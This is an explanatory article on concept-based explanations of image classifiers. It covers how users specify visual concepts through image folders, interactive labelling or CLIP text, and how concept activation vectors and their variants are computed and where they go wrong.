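# Explaining individual predictions and comparing models with user-defined visual concepts

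## What it means to explain a model with chosen concepts

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI, the study of why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. It relates a model's output to properties that people have words for, such as stripes, shadow or a human face, instead of to individual pixels. A user-defined concept is a property that a person picks and specifies with example images, labels or words. It need not be one of the categories the model predicts. The person can then ask whether the concept affected a particular prediction, and whether it affects a second model in the same way.

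A tench is a freshwater fish that anglers like to pose with, so many photographs labelled "tench" also show a person. A model that gives a photograph this label may be responding to the fish or to the person holding it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, describe this kind of question as routine for developers, and in their own test human faces did matter for "tench". Measuring accuracy on more photographs of the same sort cannot answer it, because the fish and the angler often appear together. A model that depends on the angler would do well on those photographs but might fail on a tench in a tank.

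### Scores, activations and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score, or logit, for each class on a fixed list. A standard last step turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one: pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sₖ is the score of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Because each probability depends on all the scores, it can change even when the score of its own class stays the same. With only two classes, a tench score of 2 and a goldfish score of 0 give "tench" a probability of 0.88. If the goldfish score rises to 2, that probability drops to 0.5. Some explanation methods track the score and others the probability, so it helps to check which one a method uses.

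Most image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on labelled images. A layer's outputs for a given image are the image's activations at that layer. There may be thousands of activations, which together form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per activation. Choosing a layer divides the network into two parts. The first turns the image into activations, and the second turns those activations into class scores. Many concept methods work with the activations passed between these two parts.

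A gradient gives a slope for each input number, which is the rate at which a class score would change if that number alone rose very slightly. Software can compute it for the pixels or for the activations of any layer. Slopes describe only small changes, so a feature can have a slope near zero even though removing it altogether would change the label.

A linear classifier is a simple model that sorts vectors into two classes, "yes" and "no". For a vector **a**, it computes **w** · **a** + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. The boundary between the classes is flat, and **w** is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the "yes" side. If someone trains such a classifier to separate a layer's activations for striped images from its activations for other images, **w** is a direction that represents stripes at that layer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues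 (2017) named this direction a concept activation vector, or CAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

All this can happen after training, with the network's weights frozen, and is then called "post-hoc" explanation. The alternative is to build a model from the start with a layer whose units stand for named concepts. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) says that post-hoc methods work on existing models without reducing their accuracy, but don't guarantee that a model uses the concepts in its explanation.

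### What a heat map leaves open

The usual tool for explaining an image classifier is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance for the prediction. The simplest kind plots the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Others are made by covering parts of the image and recording how the output changes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) describes these maps as among the dominant forms of visual explanation, but notes repeated doubts about how far to trust them.

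A heat map shows which part of the tench photograph influenced the prediction. If the bright area covers only the angler's face, the developer has most of an answer. But if it covers the hands gripping the fish, the network might be responding to skin, scales, or the outline of something long held sideways, and the map would look the same in each case. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes this problem in bird classification, where heat maps for different species tend to highlight the head or upper body and look almost identical, so the viewer can only guess whether colour, texture or shape determined the classification.

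*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes heat maps as showing "where" and concepts as showing "what". In its example, a standard network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map marked some regions but did not make the error easier to understand. The paper's method, which looks for recurring patterns in the activations, identified two concepts, dirt and the ski pants that people wear when they clear snow from a driveway.

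People can also misread the maps. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out roughly whether each one depended on the object or the caption. Then 50 people looked at heat maps and rated how important the object and the caption had been to the network. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment shows that a plausible-looking map can leave people no better informed, but it covered only two kinds of map and two levels of caption noise, so the result may not apply to every heat map.

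The same paper points out that viewers cannot choose which concept a map picks up, a limitation that better maps would not fix. A viewer who wants to know about faces must rely on the faces being in a separate part of the picture from everything else of interest.

### One prediction or a whole class

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a model called a particular photograph a tench, while a global explanation covers a class, such as whether the model relies on people to recognise tench. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) defines both using the drop in class probability when a concept is hidden in an image. The local result is the drop for one image, and the global result is the average drop over many images that show the concept, which is then adjusted for noise.

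Averaging a concept's effect over many images loses information. Suppose that hiding the angler lowers the tench probability by 0.4 in half of the photographs and raises it by 0.4 in the other half. The average effect is zero, even though hiding the angler changed the probability in every photograph. A global result also depends on which images are included. A local explanation suits a disputed case, such as one patient's scan, but it may not apply to other images. Kim and colleagues warn that local methods can give contradictory explanations for two images of the same class.

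The distinction between global and local methods is not always clear. Poeta and colleagues list TCAV, the class-level test built on CAVs, as a global method, while Tokas and colleagues say it provides local attribution. Both descriptions are defensible, because TCAV computes a number for each image and then reports the share of images in the class for which that number is positive.

### Chosen concepts and extracted concepts

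A person can choose the concept in advance, or an algorithm can search the model's activations for recurring patterns that a person then tries to name. CRAFT takes the second approach. When Fel and colleagues applied it to the class "chain saw", it found patterns that they interpreted as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Such a search can find concepts, like jeans, that few people would have thought to test.

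That is the main advantage of extraction, which also doesn't require collecting labelled examples. The difficulty is in naming the patterns. Images that lie close together in a network's activations may not share anything a person would call a concept, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and a single label can obscure differences within a mixed group. Extraction also makes it harder to compare two models, because each network yields its own set of patterns and someone has to decide which ones correspond.

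When a person chooses a concept, its meaning is fixed beforehand, at least as well as the examples or words define it, and they can test any number of models for it. But they have to think of the relevant concept first. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe cases where several concepts on the list are mildly related to the prediction but the most important one is missing. Some of what a network learns may have no everyday name. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reviews the evidence and thinks it likely that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. The two approaches therefore suit different stages of an investigation, extraction for finding candidate concepts and user choice for testing them.

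### Present, encoded and used

A concept can be present in an image, encoded by the model, or used by the model. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. The concept "person" is present if the photograph shows a person, which we can check by looking. The model encodes the concept if someone can read it from the activations, for instance with a linear classifier. The model uses the concept if the output depends on it. Use is the hardest to establish, and the most direct test is to change the concept, in the image or in the activations, and see whether the output changes too.

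Freiesleben makes a similar distinction in defining when part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept appears, and removing or altering it must change the concept's role in the prediction. Reading a concept from activations meets only the first condition. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) repeat the standard warning that the classifier used to read the concept may pick up a correlation the network doesn't use, because researchers train the classifier separately from the network.

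In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of one of these claims holding while another does not. They trained networks to classify photographs of skin lesions. One network never saw images with a synthetic microscope lens pasted into them. For another, they pasted this artifact into 40% of the training images of melanoma, a skin cancer. This made the artifact a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. They then ran both networks on the same 2,459 test images, in which 10% of the melanoma pictures carried the artifact, and estimated how much of the variation in each layer's activations the artifact accounted for.

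Both networks received images containing the artifact and encoded it in their early layers. It faded over the last few layers of the clean network but kept a large share in the other network through to the class scores. Someone who examined only an early layer would have found the artifact in both and could have wrongly concluded that the clean network relied on it. ICON is a statistic about activations and does not involve an intervention. The conclusion about which network used the artifact is persuasive here because the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves and had separately measured how much of each network's accuracy depended on it.

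A network can also encode and use a concept that is absent from the picture. If Fel and colleagues have interpreted their pattern correctly, the network encoded ski pants and used them as evidence for "shovel" when the picture contained only an astronaut's suit on the Moon.

### From single units to causal tests

This line of work began by matching concepts to single units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a dataset with labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and checked which units became active in the labelled regions. As they acknowledged, the method could find only concepts that the dataset contained. With CAVs, introduced the same year, a concept could be a direction across a whole layer rather than a single unit, and users could supply their own examples, in some cases as few as 30 pictures from a search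 engine.

Later work made it easier to specify a concept. Zhao and colleagues built an interactive system in which a user starts with four or five examples that show the concept and four or five that don't, then corrects the system's mistakes. Models such as CLIP, which place images and text in one shared space, made it possible to specify a concept with words alone. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, average the embeddings of several captions that mention a concept, so they need no labelled images of it.

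The most recent methods focus on the third claim, that the prediction depends on the concept. Canizales and colleagues object that sensitivity to a concept does not show that the concept was necessary or sufficient for an output, so they erase concepts from the activations and check whether the label changes. *OCCAM* (2026) instead removes concepts from the image, as Tokas and colleagues do by masking. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) generates altered versions of a face to test whether the classifier would still label the person young if, for example, their hair were grey. The survey by Poeta and colleagues describes an earlier causal method, CaCE, which compares a classifier's output on generated images with and without a concept.

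Statisticians have also asked how much of a result is noise or coincidence. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) treated a concept's importance as a hypothesis to test, either for a model overall or for a single prediction. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) worked out how far a CAV shifts when the random comparison images change. ICON similarly aims to separate a concept's own share of the activations from that of other concepts that often occur with it.

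Causal tests can also be hard to interpret. Masking the angler's face leaves a blank or blurred patch that may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the patch itself may cause part of any change in the output.

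## How a person specifies a visual concept

Anyone who wants to test whether a model uses the concept "shadow" must first decide what counts as a shadow. It could mean the dark shape that a tree casts on a road, or any dim part of a picture, and a model might respond to one and not the other. A person can specify the concept in three main ways: by collecting example images, by labeling small pieces of images while a program learns from the corrections, or by describing the concept in words.

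### A folder of example images

To define a concept activation vector, the user supplies one set of images that show the concept and a negative set of images that don't. The vector comes from a linear classifier that separates the two sets' activations at one layer.

The negative set shapes the concept's meaning as much as the examples do. If the examples are striped fabrics and the negatives are random photographs, the classifier can separate the two sets by detecting fabric. If the negatives are plain fabrics, it has to rely on the stripes.

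Some properties are hard to separate because they nearly always occur together. In *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024) searched for words to describe a direction in an early layer of a network trained on animal photographs. Their method suggested "underwater" when it used the whole images that best matched the direction, but "blue" when it used only the small regions that the layer responds to. So a user who tries to define "underwater" with a set of underwater photographs may get a vector for blue instead.

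Images that show only one concept are also scarce. Broden, the labelled dataset from *Network Dissection*, has 63,305 images for 1,197 concepts, but most of them show several concepts. *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) kept only the images that contained a single concept, which left 17,746 images and 468 concepts, or about 38 images each. It trained vectors for nine networks from ten positive and ten negative images per concept. On the remaining images, the resulting classifiers were 65% to 73% accurate, depending on the network, where guessing would give 50%. Twenty images are therefore enough to produce a vector, but often a poor one. In medicine even twenty may be expensive, because a specialist has to label them.

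### Labelling pieces of images

ConceptExtract, the interactive system by Zhao and colleagues, doesn't require a folder in advance. It first cuts a collection of images into rectangular patches or superpixels (irregular regions of similar neighbouring pixels). For a test on ten classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it cut 2,000 images into about 12 superpixels each. The system then resizes each piece to the model's input size, fills any empty area with grey, runs the result through the model and stores the activations from one layer.

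The user then sees the pieces laid out on a screen. A method called t-SNE places pieces with similar activations close together in two dimensions, and a grid stops them from overlapping. Coloured borders can mark pieces from misclassified images, which helps the user find concepts connected with errors. In the ImageNet test, one such cluster showed orange and black stripes.

After the user labels a few pieces that show the concept and a few that don't, the program generates 200 training images of each kind by flipping, rotating, shearing, blurring or greying the labelled ones. This assumes that the changes leave the concept intact, which isn't always true. For example, greying a piece with orange and black stripes trains the system to ignore the orange.

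The program uses these images to train a concept extractor, a very small network that takes the stored activations as input. It has one convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at every position, followed by a step that keeps the highest value and a function that converts that value to a score from 0 to 1. A score near 1 is a confident prediction that the piece contains the concept, a score near 0 is a confident prediction that it doesn't, and 0.5 favors neither. Training doesn't change the model under study, and one round took about 50 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

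The user then filters the pieces by score and looks for confident errors, such as a striped awning that scores 0.9 for tiger stripes. They label these as counterexamples and train the extractor again. After several rounds for orange and black stripes, almost every piece that scored above 0.75 showed them, and no piece below 0.5 did. The user ends up with a trained extractor and a ranked collection of pieces, which Zhao and colleagues then used to compare models.

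The procedure was tested on photographs of roads with small obstacles, such as lost cargo. The model being studied was a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, here as road, obstacle or background. The dataset also has finer labels for particular obstacles, including dogs and "bobby cars" (toy cars that children ride). The model had never trained on these finer labels, so they could serve as concepts with known answers.

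The chosen schedule was 10-4-4-4: ten positive and ten negative patches in the first round, then four of each in three more rounds, for 44 labels in total. With this schedule, the user-guided extractor was more precise than one trained by standard active learning, in which the program requests labels for the patches where its predictions are least certain. Both used the same small network and the same number of labels. User-guided versions with fewer labels, down to two positives and two negatives per round, were also more precise. For the category "standard objects", about 3% of the data was enough for 80% precision among the 100 highest-scoring patches.

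The comparison doesn't show why the users did better, because they had two advantages over the baseline. They chose the patches, and they marked the area that contained the concept. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts of the interface helped most. They did find that carefully outlining the concept worked no better than drawing a rectangle around it.

### When an extractor fails

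Bobby cars were much harder to extract. Even an extractor trained on all the patches fell below 50% precision beyond its top 50, so a shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation. Either the extractor was too simple or the segmentation model's activations didn't contain the necessary information.

To find out, Zhao and colleagues kept the same patches and concepts but took the activations from VGG-16, a well-trained image classifier. Among the top 50 patches, precision rose from about 0.4 to 0.7 for bobby cars and from about 0.5 to 0.9 for dogs. They concluded that a simple extractor is good enough, and that when it fails, the likely cause is the model's activations. This is plausible because dogs and toy cars are both obstacles in the original model's task, so its training did not reward telling them apart.

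The VGG-16 result suggests that the labels were adequate and that the extractor isn't too weak for the concept in general, but it doesn't show that the segmentation model lacks the concept. The extractor read only one layer of that model, and the information might be in another layer or in a form that a single convolutional layer can't detect. Zhao and colleagues tried adding layers to the extractor, but this generally made it harder to train. The segmentation model may also have been at a disadvantage because it was trained on whole road scenes, while the patches were enlarged cut-outs.

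If bobby cars appeared in 2% of the patches, for example, a precision of 0.4 would also be twenty times better than picking patches at random. The safest conclusion is that this extractor could not reliably detect the concept from this layer. To claim that the concept was absent, someone would need to try several layers and larger extractors with plenty of labels, and even then a different extractor might detect it.

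### A description in words

CLIP is a vision-language model with two encoders, one for images and one for text, that map their inputs to vectors in a shared space. Training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The vector for the text "a photo of a dog" is therefore more similar to the vectors of dog photographs than to those of other pictures.

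A program turns a word into a concept vector by inserting the word into a set of caption templates, such as "a sketch of a …" or "a blurry photo of a …", and averaging the text vectors of the resulting captions. Averaging reduces the influence of any one phrasing. Adjectives need slightly different captions. For example, *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses "a photo of a metallic object" for "metallic".

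CLIP's text vectors and image vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space. Canizales and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average text vector from each concept vector and the average image vector from each image's vector, then scaling all the vectors to length one. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine similarity of their two vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

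If the model under study is CLIP itself, nothing more is necessary. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) works entirely in CLIP's space, with directions for concepts such as feathers, metal and sky. Any other model has its own activation space, where CLIP's vectors have no meaning. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a linear map is often enough to connect the two. They ran the same images through both models and chose a matrix W and a vector d to minimise the average of

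‖W z + d − y‖²

where z is the other model's activation vector for an image and y is CLIP's vector for the same image. For a network with 4,096 activations and a CLIP space of 512 dimensions, W has 512 rows and 4,096 columns. Fitting the map takes many images but no concept labels, and afterwards the user can test any number of words.

The concept still corresponds to a single direction, Wᵀ**v**, in the original model's activations. If **v** is the concept vector in CLIP's space, then **v** · (W z + d) = (Wᵀ**v**) · z + **v** · d, so the concept's strength depends on z only through (Wᵀ**v**) · z, apart from the constant **v** · d and the scaling in the cosine.

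Moayeri and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 classifier using 28 labelled attributes. On average, a random image with an attribute scored higher than a random image without it about 80% of the time. Models trained only on ImageNet photographs could also recognise colours and textures by name, and most were better at colours than CLIP. These models barely beat chance on handwritten and printed digits, where CLIP also did poorly.

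*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) maps in the opposite direction, from CLIP's space to the model's, so the resulting vector can be combined directly with the model's gradients. Moayeri and colleagues had found this direction less effective, possibly because CLIP's space usually has fewer dimensions than the model's. Nicolson and colleagues also train the mappings so that vectors, including text vectors, return to roughly where they started after being mapped to the other space and back.

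Huang and colleagues use CLIP to score about 1,000 images for a concept, then train a direction in the other model to give those images similar scores, which avoids the need for a map. At first this did worse than ordinary concept vectors because the two models' scores had different distributions. After corrections for this and other problems, accuracy on ResNet-50 was 76%, compared with 71% for ordinary vectors. But the improved vectors were also trained on the same twenty labelled images as the ordinary ones, so the experiment shows that text can supplement examples but not that it can replace them.

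### Errors between the word and the model

Some errors come from CLIP, before the map is applied. Moayeri and colleagues observed that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, so "skis without snow" may produce much the same vector as "skis with snow". They instead scored "skis" and "snow" separately and selected images that scored high on "skis" and low on "snow". CLIP may also have learned a concept badly. Schmalwasser and colleagues, who use CLIP to find words for existing vectors, warn that its mistakes carry over into their results. Their method described a vector for the handwritten digit one as "makefile".

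The map adds its own errors because it learns any pattern that helps predict CLIP's vectors on the training images, including coincidences. Suppose a model encodes anglers but not tench. If the two usually appear together in the training images, the map can use the model's encoding of anglers to predict the part of CLIP's vector that represents tench. The model would then appear to encode tench even though it had never learned that concept.

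Canizales and colleagues checked their maps by sending activations to CLIP's space and back, then measuring the change with ordinary concept vectors. On a few hand-picked images, the strength of "horns" fell from 0.77 to 0.65 for ResNet18, but from 0.99 to 0.44 for VGG19. The strength of "wings" in VGG19 rose from almost zero to 0.33. They suspect that VGG19's changes come from compressing its 4,096 activations into 512 dimensions. A round trip combines the errors of two maps, so it may exaggerate the error of either one.

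How the return map is computed also matters. Canizales and colleagues first inverted W algebraically. When they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and mapped the result back, the measured strength of "wheels" rose from 0.93 to 10.6. Fitting a separate return map on images gave more sensible values.

It can be hard to tell which step caused a strange result. Nicolson and colleagues ranked sentences from radiology reports by their effect on a chest X-ray classifier. One of the top sentences for "no finding" described a fractured wire in the breastbone. They suggest that the classifier may really use unexpected features, the map may be imperfect, or the gradients may be noisy.

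Even so, the method detected a shortcut they had planted. They removed training images of patients who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. For the classifier trained on the biased data, 44 of the top 50 sentences for collapsed lung mentioned support devices, compared with 13 for the normal classifier. The contrast is strong evidence of the shortcut, but someone who saw only the normal classifier's list might have mistaken those 13 sentences for a sign of serious bias.

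### Asking a segmentation model to find the concept

A user can also specify a concept in words with a promptable segmentation model. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes a short noun phrase, a box around an example, or both, and outlines every match in an image. The model produces masks rather than a concept vector, but a user could run it over thousands of photographs to collect positive and negative examples, then train a vector in the usual way. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses similar tools to locate named concepts, but it does so within a new classifier, not to explain an existing one.

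SAM 3 reached 74% of estimated human performance on its own benchmark from text alone. When Carion and colleagues simulated a user who corrects the model's mistakes with example boxes, three boxes added 21.6 points on a 100-point scale. They point out that even short phrases are ambiguous. "Mouse" could be an animal or a device, people disagree about what counts as "large", and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. The model often can't handle specialised terms without further training, which matters for work such as *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026), where the prompt is "lesions" or a box around a lesion.

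A precise outline doesn't guarantee that the model has found the right concept. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited images to create 2,146 misleading cases and found that segmentation models often draw accurate masks when prompted with the wrong name. For example, when they placed a teddy bear in a snowy scene and prompted SAM 3 with "polar bear", it confidently outlined the teddy bear. The cases were designed to mislead, so the error rate on ordinary photographs is probably lower. But a folder of "polar bears" collected by prompting such a model could partly represent snow.

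Concepts that aren't objects, such as shadows and edges, cause a different problem because a segmenter may represent them internally without detecting them. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) finds this in SAM 3 and adds a trained branch that reads these concepts out without changing the original model. Until such tools are common, someone interested in "shadow" should check for shadows the segmenter missed as well as the masks it produced.

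### Cost, meaning and whose concept it is

Words take by far the least work once the map exists. Nicolson and colleagues used 5,000 sentences, and collecting that many folders would be impractical. ConceptExtract needed 44 labels for each concept in the road experiment, but each new model requires a new extractor. Folders take the most work, but anyone can reuse them with any number of models.

Words convey meaning less reliably. They work well for a property with an agreed name, but a folder of images can show something that has no name, such as a texture that only a pathologist would notice. But a folder also includes everything else its images have in common, which the user may not notice. Interactive labelling helps because each confident error shows the user what the extractor has picked up by mistake, and the user can correct it with a counterexample.

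The methods also differ in whose concept they test. A folder of images reflects the concept of whoever chose them, while words rely on what CLIP learned from its captions, which may not be what a radiologist means by "opacity". Nicolson and colleagues reduced this problem for X-rays by using a biomedical version of CLIP. In ConceptExtract, the user decides every label, but the model under study determines which pieces appear together on the screen. If that model doesn't encode shadows, they may be scattered across the layout, and the user may never think of the concept. Collecting the pieces with a different model would avoid this.

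An image folder has an advantage for comparing two models because both receive the same images. A text concept passes through a separate map for each model, so a difference in the results could come from the maps. It therefore makes sense to screen many candidate concepts with text, then collect images for the few that seem to matter. Even twenty labelled images would let the user check whether the text vector separates them correctly.

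## Finding a concept in a model's activations

Once a person has collected concept images and negative images, a program can compute the concept's direction, its CAV. The person can then test whether moving an image's activations in that direction raises a class score, and measure the share of the class's images for which it does.

### From two sets of images to a vector

The first step is to choose a layer and split the model there, so that f(x) = h(g(x)). Here g turns the image x into activations, and h turns the activations into class scores. The program runs both sets of images through g and fits a linear classifier, **w** · **a** + b, to separate the resulting activations. Dividing **w** by its length gives the CAV:

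**v** = **w** / ‖**w**‖

The vector **v** is the unit normal to the classifier's boundary. Moving the activations a distance ε along **v** raises the classifier's output by ε‖**w**‖, while moving them parallel to the boundary doesn't change it. The usual classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to maximize the margin between the two sets.

A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions with many numbers at each one. The last such layer of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each, or 100,352 activations. Kim and colleagues join these into one vector, so the classifier has separate weights for stripes in the top left and stripes in the bottom right. Nicolson et al. (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, use CAVs that depend on position to test whether a model responds to a concept the same way wherever it appears. Taking the average or maximum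 over all positions instead leaves 2,048 numbers. This saves memory and probably reduces noise, according to Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

The negative images can also show contrasting concepts. Kim and colleagues train a CAV on striped textures against dotted and meshed ones, and call the result a relative CAV. It points from dots and meshes towards stripes, so a test that uses it measures the effect of stripes compared with those textures, not the effect of stripes alone.

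### What held-out accuracy shows

With 120 images and 100,352 activations, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the images were sorted at random. Accuracy on the training images therefore means little, and the classifier has to be tested on new images.

High accuracy on these held-out images shows that some difference between the two sets can be read from the layer. Kim and colleagues used this accuracy to estimate where a network learns different concepts. Colours were easy to read at every layer, while the accuracy for objects rose in later layers.

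But the classifier may have learned something other than the intended concept. One way to check is to rank new images by how closely their activations point in the direction of the CAV. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. We also can't tell from the classifier's accuracy whether the model uses the concept in its predictions, because the classifier doesn't involve h, the part of the model that produces the class scores.

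High accuracy also does not guarantee that the vector points in the right direction. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) rotated classifier vectors in two- and three-dimensional examples and found that the classification loss stayed low over a considerable range of angles. Two vectors can therefore separate the images about equally well but lead to different conclusions about how the concept affects a class score.

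### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Stripes raise the first by 1 and don't affect the second. Both also rise and fall with the brightness of the image, which is unrelated to stripes:

a₁ = s + z + e₁

a₂ = z + e₂

Here s is 1 for striped images and 0 for others. The effect of brightness, z, has variance 0.5, and the independent noise terms e₁ and e₂ each have variance 0.1. Adding stripes changes only a₁, so the concept direction is (1, 0). Both activations contain z, so their noise is correlated, with variance 0.6 in each and covariance 0.5.

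A classifier that uses only a₁ will often confuse a bright plain image with a dark striped one. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the two sets are the same size, it is right 74% of the time. But a₂ carries information about brightness, so subtracting some of it from a₁ removes much of the noise. With the best weights, (1, −0.83), the average gap between the two sets is still 1, but the noise variance falls from 0.6 to 0.18 and accuracy rises to 88%.

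These weights detect stripes best, but they point about 40 degrees away from the concept direction. Moving along them raises a₁ and lowers a₂, which amounts to adding stripes and darkening the image.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) analyse a more general version of this example, with noise at any angle. They prove that logistic regression and SVMs both tend to favour directions with less noise, because the sets are easier to separate along them. Scale causes a similar problem. If a₁ were recorded in units a thousand times smaller, stripes would change it by a thousand times as much, but logistic regression would give it a weight a thousand times smaller. Rescaling the activations first reduces this problem, but researchers often skip that step.

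### The pattern-based CAV

Pahde and colleagues reverse the prediction. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict each activation from the label, which isolates the part of the activations that changes with the concept. The result is the pattern-based CAV:

**v**ₚₐₜ = cov(**a**, t) / var(t) = (1 / (n var(t))) Σᵢ (**a**ᵢ − **ā**)(tᵢ − t̄)

The label tᵢ is 1 if image i shows the concept and 0 otherwise, **a**ᵢ is the image's activation vector, n is the number of images, and bars denote averages. With these labels, the formula reduces to the average activation vector of the concept images minus that of the negative images. In the example, average brightness is the same in both sets, so it cancels out and leaves (1, 0).

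The idea comes from brain imaging, where researchers try to read mental states from recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes how a decoder can give weight to brain sources that carry no relevant signal, because this cancels noise they share with other sources. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the recordings corrects this. In the example, if half the images are striped, the same step turns (1, −0.83) into (0.43, 0), which points in the concept direction.

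To find the true direction in real networks and test the method against it, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a skin photograph with and without a timestamp, and subtracted one image's activation vector from the other's. They did the same with the brightness of hand X-rays and with the body parts of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's vector, while the SVM's vector separated the images better.

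They also used the vectors to correct a network. They trained VGG16 on skin photographs in which a timestamp appeared only in melanoma images, then trained it further with a penalty on the output's slope along the CAV. Before the correction, the network was 28% accurate on test images that all had a timestamp. The correction raised this to 36% with the SVM's vector and 69% with the pattern-based one, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 80% or more. On the other architectures, the pattern-based vector's advantage over the best classifier-based vector was much smaller.

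Averaging removes only noise that is unrelated to the concept. If the striped images are also brighter than the others, the difference between the averages includes brightness. When an artifact occurs mostly in one class, Delzer and Bender advise taking both sets of images from the same class, since otherwise the vector combines the artifact with features of the class. Pahde and colleagues still consider a classifier's vector the better choice for deciding whether an image contains a concept, as opposed to testing the concept's effect.

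### A faster calculation

Fitting classifiers takes a long time when a layer has a million activations and a test requires hundreds of vectors. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replace the classifier with an average:

**v** ∝ **μ**_c − **μ**

Here **μ**_c is the average activation vector of the concept images and **μ** is the average over all images in both sets. The program then scales the result to length one. Since **μ** lies on the line between the averages of the two sets, FastCAV points in the same direction as the pattern-based CAV with yes-or-no labels.

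The two groups value this direction for opposite reasons. Pahde and colleagues recommend it because it differs from the classifier's direction, while Schmalwasser and colleagues present it as a fast substitute for the classifier. They show that the two directions match under strong assumptions:

- The activations of each set follow a normal distribution, and the sets are the same size.
- Within each set, the activations vary equally in every direction, with no correlations.
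- The layer has far more activations than there are images, so that nearly every image helps to determine the SVM's boundary.

The second assumption fails in the stripes example, where brightness makes the two activations vary together. It probably fails in real networks too. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet models, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones for each vector. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across models, an angle of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. That is close for vectors with hundreds of thousands of entries, but the two kinds can still give different results. Their held-out accuracy was about the same.

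FastCAV was 46 times faster on average and up to 64 times at most. For one layer with 812,416 activations, it took 4.7 seconds per vector instead of 283. This speed makes larger studies practical. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and, after every pass through the training data, computed vectors for dozens of textures against 100 random sets. The textures became easier to detect in the activations as training went on, and the early and middle layers encoded them better than the late ones. "Wave" was the easiest texture to detect in the first block of layers but ranked 32nd in the last.

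### Concepts that have no single direction

Some concepts don't fit a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If the four classes lie at the corners of a square in the activation space, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, a straight line can separate any one class from the rest, so the network can classify all four. But no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. The pattern-based CAV fails too, because both sets average to the centre of the square and the difference between their averages is zero.

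Crabbé and van der Schaar represent such a concept as a region, called a concept activation region. They start with a kernel κ, a function that is larger the closer two points are. At any point **p** in the activation space, the concept's density is

ρ(**p**) = (1/N) Σᵢ κ(**p**, **a**ᵢ⁺) − (1/N) Σᵢ κ(**p**, **a**ᵢ⁻)

where **a**ᵢ⁺ and **a**ᵢ⁻ are the activations of the N concept images and N negative images. The density is positive where concept images are more concentrated, so tigers and zebras can each have their own part of the region. To avoid comparing every new point with every example, they use an SVM with a curved boundary, which needs only some of the examples.

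The experiments used handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions identified concepts in new examples more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in later layers. A layer may therefore contain a concept even if a linear classifier fails to find it.

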